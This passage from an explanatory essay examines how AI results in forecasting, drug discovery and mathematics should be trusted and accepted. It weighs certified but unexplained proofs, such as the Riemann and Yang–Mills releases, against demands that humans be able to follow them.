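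The same caution applies to the newest cyclone forecasts. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model trained on weather data and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Its five-day forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based system. It also predicted wind speeds better than a specialised regional model. These are the developers' own figures, though forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center took part in the study and already use the model. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that a related DeepMind model predicted storm positions more accurately than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms they scored in 2025, but still underestimated peak winds.

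These results make AI models a sensible choice for forecasting the storms of the next few years. They don't show how well the models would forecast a storm stronger than any on record, because the training data included strong storms. Physics-based models have an advantage here, since the equations of motion don't depend on how often a storm has occurred. The advantage is partial because these models also contain approximations that people have adjusted to fit past weather.

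People can also check a forecast against known physics, but this check is imperfect. Near the centre of a cyclone, the wind and the pressure should balance in a known way. Sun and colleagues found that the forecasts broke this rule within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data included strong storms. Because both models had this fault, people couldn't use the check to tell the useful model from the dangerous one.

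### Replacing a network with a formula

Symbolic regression searches for short formulas that fit data. A typical program starts with random formulas, alters and combines the ones that fit best, and keeps the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. The result is a curve that shows how much accuracy each increase in complexity adds, and scientists can then choose a formula from it.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers trained a neural network on 30 years of observations of planets and moons, then used symbolic regression to extract Newton's law of gravitation from it. The method also yielded the masses of the planets and moons. But the researchers had to assume several symmetries and physical laws, and they knew what they were looking for, so the case doesn't show that the method can find a new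 law.

In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues applied the method to a problem where nobody knew the formula. A halo is a clump of dark matter, and they wanted to predict how dense the matter around each halo is from the halos nearby. They trained a network on a simulated universe and then searched for formulas that reproduced what its parts did. Here are the formulas they compared, with the number of fitted constants as a rough measure of complexity:

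| What the formula uses | Fitted constants | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same density everywhere) | 1 | 0.421 |
| Total mass of nearby halos | 3 | 0.121 |
| Speeds and distances of nearby halos | 7 | 0.120 |
| Masses and distances of nearby halos | 7 | 0.088 |

The formula in the last row can be written in two lines:

```
density = C1 + S / (C2 + C3·M)
S = the sum, over nearby halos, of (C4 + m) / (C5 + (C6·r)^C7)
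```

Here M is the halo's mass, m is a neighbour's mass and r is the distance between them. The third formula is worth using only when the masses are unknown, because it adds four constants and hardly reduces the error. Someone who wants a rule of thumb could use the formula with three constants. Most scientists would choose the last formula, because its error is 27% smaller and a reader can still see what each part does.

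To compare the accuracy of the network and the formula, Cranmer and colleagues set aside the 20% of halos in the densest surroundings and fitted both to the rest. On the halos used for fitting, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081, about 28% higher. On the halos set aside, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089.

This is one test on simulated data, and a formula can also fail badly outside the range it was fitted to. But the same pattern has appeared in climate research. In 2024 Arthur Grundner and colleagues published a formula for cloud cover with 11 fitted constants that explained 94% of the variation in their data, close to what neural networks achieved. It also adapted better than the networks to a different set of data. Such results depend on a short formula existing. Nobody has found one that gives a protein's shape from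 its sequence, and there may not be one.

### A new class of antibiotics

Scientists can also keep the network and look for the reasons behind its predictions. In 2023 a team led by James Collins at MIT, with Felix Wong as first author, used this approach to look for antibiotics:

1. They tested 39,312 compounds to see which stopped *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and which harmed human cells.
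2. They trained networks on the results and used them to score about 12 million other compounds.
3. For promising compounds, a search program removed atoms to find a small fragment that the network still rated as a likely antibiotic.
4. They grouped compounds that shared a fragment, and tested 283 compounds in the laboratory.

Compounds in these groups were more likely to work than the others. One group killed bacteria resistant to the antibiotics methicillin and vancomycin, and a compound from it reduced infections in mice.

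The fragments explained the network's predictions, but they didn't explain why the compounds killed bacteria. Laboratory tests suggested that the compounds disrupt the difference in acidity that bacteria maintain across their membranes. The team didn't need an explanation just to find an antibiotic, since the same laboratory had found one, halicin, in 2020 with a network whose predictions nobody could explain. But with the fragments, chemists had a class of related molecules to work on and knew which part to keep.

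The 2023 study went no further than tests in mice, and most drug candidates that work in mice never reach patients. The laboratory has since moved from searching for molecules to designing them. In 2025 it reported that it had made 24 newly designed molecules, that seven were active against bacteria, and that two of those worked in mice. These results fit Duede's argument well, because the evidence that the drugs work comes from tests on bacteria and mice, and would be just as good if the explanations had been wrong.

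### Whether a person can learn what the machine found

Krenn and colleagues set out three roles that AI systems and other advanced programs can play in scientific understanding:

- **Computational microscope.** The program provides information that experiments can't, such as a simulation of the coronavirus's spike protein that revealed a new function for the sugars attached to it.
- **Resource of inspiration.** It produces something surprising, which people then explain and generalise. The knot network did this.
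- **Agent of understanding.** It develops a new insight and applies it elsewhere by itself. In 2022 they knew of no program that had done so.

Krenn and colleagues borrow their idea of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without an exact calculation. For example, someone who knows that a gas consists of moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because the molecules hit the walls harder and more often. By this standard AlphaFold 2 did not directly provide new understanding, and Krenn and colleagues call it an oracle.

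Their test for an agent of understanding is whether it can pass its understanding on. A teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the teacher and the student separately, in several contexts. If the referee can't tell whose explanations are better, the teacher has understood the theory.

The test's advantage is that nobody needs to look inside the machine. But it doesn't check whether the theory is true, so a persuasive teacher of a false theory could pass. Krenn and colleagues acknowledge this and set the question aside. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) also questions whether a machine needs to understand anything to bring new understanding to people. The knot network suggests that a machine doesn't need to. The test is therefore more useful for finding out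 what people have learned than what a machine understands.

### Whether prediction is enough

Some people think science can do without such understanding. The philosopher Carl Hempel regarded understanding as a psychological by-product of science. Medicine gives this view some support. Doctors used aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation. A randomised trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows why. If a method keeps making correct predictions in careful tests, it seems perverse to reject it only because no one can explain it.

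The opposing view is that people need explanations when they want to change something, apply a result elsewhere or find errors. In the 1990s researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, scoring 0.86 on the measure used for the aftershocks, against 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. But another model, trained on the same data, produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of dying.

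The prediction that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die was correct, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had saved many of them. A hospital that used this prediction to send such patients home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. The researchers couldn't tell what else their neural network had learned, so they recommended a less accurate model that they could understand. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues showed that giving up accuracy may have been unnecessary. Their readable model scored 0.858 on pneumonia data, slightly better than an opaque alternative at 0.846, and doctors could find the asthma rule in it and remove it.

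A randomised trial would have exposed the problem without any explanation, but patients would have died in it, and people have to suspect a problem before they can design a trial to detect it. Checking the readable rule took almost no effort, because any doctor could see that it was absurd. The better the available tests are and the easier they are to run, the less scientists need an explanation. They need one less for predictions about 283 compounds, which chemists can test in a few weeks, than for predictions about a hurricane stronger than any on record, which nobody can test in a trial.

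## Should a result have to be followable before it is accepted?

Many mathematicians care more about explanations than doctors do, even though a proof is cheaper to test than a drug. On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 Fields Medalists published a joint statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that they described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for insight. They didn't reject AI, but according to Crónica's *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos* (2026), they warned that as true and false claims arrive ever faster, people will struggle to check them, find the new methods in them and connect them with earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed the statement within a week.

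"Accepting" a result can mean relying on it in other proofs, publishing it in a journal or library, or rewarding whoever found it. A good reason to withhold the reward may not be a good reason to doubt the result.

### The argument from error

1. Mathematicians should accept a result only after someone has checked it for errors.
2. Only people can do this, and they can check only what they can follow.
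3. So mathematicians should accept a result only if people can follow it.

People are no longer the only ones who can check proofs, because proof assistants can check them too. A defender of the argument can reply that many machine-written proofs come without a certificate. In the first round of First Proof, AI systems solved perhaps eight of the ten problems between them, but they also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage", Daniel Litt told Scientific American (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). Some faulty proofs cited a published result as if it were stronger than it is, and others contained a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, found such proofs hard to judge because no human who knew the vocabulary would make those mistakes.

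This reply shows that someone must check uncertified proofs, but not that reading them is the best way to do it. If readers tend to miss the errors that machines make, a certificate is even more useful for a machine's proof than for a person's. People still have to follow the formal statement and its definitions, since a kernel can't check whether they are the intended ones. The argument from error therefore supports a narrower rule, that people must be able to follow the statement of every result but the proof only if it has no certificate.

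### The argument from purpose

1. The purpose of mathematics is to expand human understanding.
2. A proof that nobody can follow doesn't expand it.
3. Mathematicians should accept only results that serve the purpose of mathematics.
4. So they should accept only results that people can follow.

*Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) states the first premise almost word for word, and Thurston held much the same view. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, also accepts it, but thinks that the Fields medallists' objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. No individual can fully absorb the classification of the finite simple groups, and he suggests that a "village of mathematicians" may likewise have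 to interpret what AI systems produce. The comparison is imperfect, because the mathematicians who proved the classification each understood their own part when they published it, whereas nobody could say the same of the Riemann proof on the day it was released.

The second premise is weaker than it looks, because people can learn from a proof after a machine has certified or published it. In October OpenAI released a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page. Half a page isn't a full proof, but it can be very useful to a specialist.

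Terence Tao is less hopeful. The New Indian Express quotes him as saying of the Riemann release, "It's like strip-mining the landscape." His point is that the company takes the results and leaves the area barren, because people lose their reason to explore it. He may be right, but he is objecting to how companies choose and attack problems, and refusing to accept a proof once it is public won't make the problem open again.

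Litt's thought experiment tests the third premise. He imagines a library of every possible proof, written by superintelligent AI systems. A mathematician there can read any book but can never write a new one. Litt thinks mathematicians there would be "unbelievably excited, and immediately get to work", and that his own job, which is to understand things, wouldn't change.

Every proof in the library is correct and available to everyone, so worries about error and ownership don't arise. If Litt is right, people can still pursue understanding when the library includes proofs that nobody has followed yet, and they gain nothing by discarding those proofs.

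The library leaves two problems. The first is that nearly all its books would be worthless, since for every important theorem it would hold countless facts like 83 × 97 = 8,051. Someone has to decide which books to open, and *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that choosing which notions deserve attention is the part of mathematics that no system yet does. The second is that Litt's visitors already know how to read proofs, which they learned mostly by struggling to write their own, and it isn't obvious how the next generation would learn.

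Gamburd offers a version of the argument that still holds despite the library. Publishing a theorem used to announce a result, identify its contributors and show that they understood it. A certificate only announces the result. On this view, mathematicians can believe the theorem, but they shouldn't treat its publication as the achievement it used to be.

### The argument from dependence

1. People who can't follow a result have to trust whoever produced it.
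2. A few companies own the machines that produce such results.
3. Mathematical knowledge shouldn't depend on trusting a few companies.
4. So mathematicians should accept only results that people can follow.

Gamburd supports this argument with history. Enlightenment thinkers prized mathematics because anyone with patience, peasant or prince, could verify it. If people believe theorems on a company's word, they are relying on authority again.

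Collas shares the worry and writes that "the means of production belong to someone else", but he denies that people have to take the company's word. Anyone can check a published proof without the company's permission or computers, as volunteers did with the Riemann proof, whereas a biologist who wants to test a company's claims about its model needs access, which the company can withdraw.

That answers the premise about trust, but people can depend on a company in other ways. In tests by First Proof's organisers, the best public models solved two of the ten problems, and outside groups that linked several models added only one more. Systems from Google and OpenAI solved about eight. Scientific American couldn't establish whether the companies had better models, better ways of combining them, or undisclosed human help.

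The companies also decide which problems to attack and when to publish. On 21 September, OpenAI responded to the medallists by setting up an independent mathematics advisory group that includes Martin Hairer, one of the signatories. The group will help review and share new results, but NPR reports that OpenAI ruled out taking its advice on how fast to pursue them. The pace was a large part of the complaint.

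A company could publish beautifully written papers and still control what gets solved and when, so requiring followable proofs wouldn't reduce that control much. Followable proofs would help outsiders extend a result without going back to the company, which is a real gain. Reducing the company's control over what gets solved and when would require public access to the machines.

### The case against the requirement

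A strict requirement would make mathematicians reject true and useful results. After the Riemann release, they would have had to keep treating the sharpest estimates of how many primes lie below a given number as conditional, even though James Maynard was "98 or 99%" certain of the proof, according to Hindustan Times. Engineers would fare worse, because hardly anyone who relies on the verified operating-system kernel seL4 will ever read its proof, and going back to unverified software would make nobody safer.

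Requiring a result to be followable would also make its acceptance depend on how much people can read rather than on whether it is true. If a reader can get through 1,000 lines of Lean every working day, the original Riemann code would take about 70 years to read, and the compact version, including comments and blank lines, would take less than six months. The theorem would therefore have become acceptable between Friday and Wednesday, the five days separating the two releases, although its truth had not changed.

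A defender of requiring followable proofs could fairly answer that people decide which results to accept, so any standard for acceptance will reflect what people can do. But this doesn't explain why mathematicians who want to rely on a theorem should prefer a standard that catches fewer errors.

A better defence of requiring followable proofs is that it gives AI companies a reason to explain their results. The companies want recognition from mathematicians, which is one of the few things mathematicians have that the companies can't make. If a certificate is enough to earn it, the companies have little reason to pay for explanations. This is a good argument for withholding prizes and journal space from unexplained results, but it isn't a reason to disbelieve the theorems.

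### Conrad and Calegari on the Riemann release

Brian Conrad of Stanford told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Levent Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible exposition first, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

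The best case for Conrad's position is that putting your name on a proof normally implies a promise to answer questions about it. Alpöge couldn't make that promise for the parts Claude had worked out. He would get the credit for being first while other people did the explaining, and every company would learn that rushing is rewarded. Conrad had held his former student Alessandro Masullo to the older standard and planned another year of work before any announcement.

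Frank Calegari agrees with Conrad about the goal, and tells his students that mathematics is "not a race to be the first to prove something by button pressing". But he defended Alpöge. Using Litt's analogy of a library, he said that Alpöge had found the book with the proof and taken it off the shelf, and had never claimed to have written it in the traditional sense. "Now the work on RH can begin," Calegari wrote. If Alpöge had withheld the code until he understood it, Michael Rubinstein couldn't have published a guide the next day, and nobody else could have started either.

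Conrad can fairly point out that a short delay would have done little harm. Alpöge said he should have cleaned up the code before posting it, and a team at his company shortened it drastically within five days. But a few days of tidying is a much smaller demand than full understanding, which could take years.

Calegari has the better argument on whether to release the proof, mainly because Alpöge was open about what he didn't understand. Calegari's defence also depends on the certificate. If Alpöge had released an unchecked AI proof that he couldn't explain, nobody would have known whether it was correct.

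### The rules that institutions apply

| Institution | What it requires | Is a certificate enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Clay Mathematics Institute | qualifying publication, at least two years' wait, general acceptance | no |
| *Annals of Mathematics*, for computer-assisted proofs | referees check the human part and examine how the authors guarded against errors in the rest | no |
| Mathlib | Lean accepts the code, and reviewers approve the definitions, generality and style | no |
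| arXiv, the main preprint server | authors disclose significant AI use and take responsibility for the text | not required |

Clay's conditions don't mention understanding, but general acceptance has been hard to get without it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003 and never sent it to a journal. Three teams spent the next few years writing out the details, and in 2010 the institute awarded him the prize, which he declined. So other people can supply the explanation, and the institute can withhold the money until they do, though it can comment on the result sooner. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, Gamburd reports, the institute was contemplating the news that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled".

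The *Annals* adopted its policy after its experience with Hales's proof, before there were AI systems that write the human part as well. ArXiv's disclosure rule dates from 2023, when many publishers also decided that an AI system can't be an author because it can't take responsibility. In late 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't passed peer review, because language models had made them easy to produce.

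Emily Riehl of Johns Hopkins University proposes that machine-written mathematics should count as proof only if it comes with both an account in ordinary language and a formal proof. In Lean Zulip's *Discussion* (2025), an online debate among Lean users, she explains that this standard is deliberately higher than the one people have to meet. A human proof has more evidence behind it than appears on the page, so the author can often supply a missing step, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake.

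Timothy Chow raised two objections. The first is that many proofs are partly human and partly machine-made. He once sat on a committee that gave a prize to a proof that relied on commercial software whose source code nobody could inspect, and he had to email an author for a missing component. The second is that authors can lie about using AI, and many will if admitting it means months of work with a proof assistant and denying it has no downside. Jason Rute added that he had met a doctoral student who got a key idea for his thesis from a language model and was afraid to say so.

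Chow's second objection is hard to answer while formal proofs take a lot of work to produce. It will become weaker as AI systems reduce that work, and Riehl's rule would then require little extra effort from honest authors. A rule that applied to every proof, whoever wrote it, would avoid the need to detect which proofs were written by AI.

### A verified proof that is hard to reuse

Mathlib's reviewers reject plenty of code that Lean accepts. The formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's theorems about packing balls helps to explain why. Viazovska won the Fields Medal in 2022, partly for proving which arrangement of equal balls is densest in eight dimensions. In June 2025 she, Sidharth Hariharan and others opened a public project to formalise the proof, split into small tasks that volunteers could reserve.

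Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians' work* reports that the start-up Math, Inc. contacted the team that autumn, shared some partial results and then went silent. Its AI system, Gauss, later produced the whole formal proof. Gauss also formalized the 24-dimensional version in about 120,000 lines of Lean, given only a paper about it. Hariharan's team had set aside part of the project for an undergraduate's thesis.

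The theorems are as certain as Lean can make them, but other people may not be able to build on the code. Viazovska's proof uses modular forms, highly symmetric functions that number theorists use constantly. If a machine proves each fact only for the functions this theorem needs, Lean will accept the proof, but a number theorist who needs the same fact about a different function will have to start again.

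Joseph Myers described a related risk in the Lean Zulip discussion, some months before Gauss finished. An AI system might write 1,000 proofs from awkward definitions and tidy up every one without flagging that the same inconvenience keeps recurring. Irritation at that inconvenience prompts people to redesign the definitions. People who build a library together also develop a shared understanding of why it is set up as it is.

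Some indirect evidence suggests that this applies here. In a study of proof length, Aryal found that an AI-written sphere-packing proof made much poorer use of intermediate claims than Mathlib's proofs do. This comparison measures how well the code is organised, not how often people reuse it, but people have to find a lemma before they can reuse it. Math, Inc. is now working with Hariharan and other experts.

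### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces. Solving Clay's problem requires proving that the quantum version of the theory exists mathematically and that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI said that a model had proved the first part, existence. The same day it released the model's output on two other problems, but it gave the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private.

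For the next two weeks, people outside the committee had no certificate to run or text to read. Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians who met at the Royal Society on 29 October complained that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and may create an illusion of progress.

The committee published the Lean code, about a million lines, around 10 November. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the prose version. On 25 November, 30 days after the announcement, it released everything else it had, marked as unassessed.

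Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defend the delay in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They argue that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but people have to establish whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. OpenAI's formal statement was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited earlier work. The five physicists still favour a short, fixed delay in such cases, but they concede that the people who apply such a policy shouldn't set it. The five will release material as it arrives until physicists have discussed the policy openly.

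Peter Woit of Columbia University thinks the committee missed a larger issue. Physicists usually build such a theory on a grid of points, then make the grid finer and finer. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of finer grids approaches a limit. It doesn't show that every sequence approaches the same limit, or what properties the limit has. In the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, for example, the odd-numbered terms have the limit 1 and the even-numbered terms have the limit −1. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes existence proofs of this kind unless the author also establishes further properties of the limit. He says that OpenAI hasn't done so.

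Arthur Jaffe, who wrote that description with Edward Witten, sits on the committee, and Witten has called the proof a "very important milestone". Neither fact refutes Woit, because a proof can be a milestone without doing everything the problem requires.

Woit's posts are polemical, but his complaint about secrecy in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* is strong. OpenAI had made its claim publicly, so for a month journalists could repeat it while experts couldn't examine the argument. The committee compared its delay to arXiv's practice of holding papers for a few days. One of Woit's readers replied that arXiv doesn't advertise a paper's title and abstract while holding the paper.

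The disputes over the weak statement and the compactness argument are both about what OpenAI proved. Outsiders did not need the 1,147 pages to begin debating that, and they could have begun on 26 October if OpenAI had published the formal statement and its definitions that day.

### Certificate first, explanation later

An intermediate standard would treat the different kinds of acceptance differently:

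1. The authors publish the certificate together with the formal statement, and outsiders confirm that the statement is the intended one.
2. Mathematicians can then rely on the theorem, which reference works list as certified but unexplained.
3. Journals and prize committees withhold full credit until someone has published an explanation that other specialists can use.

The Riemann release nearly met the first condition on its first day because experts had vetted Mathlib's definition long before. For Yang–Mills, even the formal statement was not published until two weeks after the release.

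If a result is accepted now and explained later, nobody has to do the explaining. Tao observed that the Riemann proof at least has a human author to consult, and Alpöge has promised to write the argument out. OpenAI named no one in the manuscripts for the ten results it published in August, and Collas complains that there was nobody to write to. Journals could at least require a named person who will answer questions.

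Paying for explanations is a harder problem. Collas reports that those ten results cost about $2,000 each in computing, not counting failed attempts or the development of the model. If a mathematician costs $12,000 a month, a month spent explaining one of them costs six times as much as finding it. For a famous problem, explaining the result costs less than finding it. Four mathematicians for a year would cost $576,000, less than a tenth of the $6 million or more that OpenAI's computing for Navier–Stokes would have cost at its public prices.

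Companies could therefore easily pay to have their most famous results explained, and they may have their own reasons to do so. Collas writes that AI companies already commission mathematicians to write training material because the published literature worked less well. But a company that pays for explanations can also choose which results get one. *The Wandering Must Continue* instead proposes "comprehension residencies", paid posts at mathematical institutes for explaining major machine proofs. Public money isn't secure, though. West Virginia University had already voted in 2023 to close its graduate programmes in mathematics to save money.

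The companies could pay into a fund, and an independent institute could choose which results to have explained. Even then, nobody will pay for a month's work on each of the hundreds of proofs that OpenAI released in October. Most will stay certified but unexplained until someone needs one enough to work it out.
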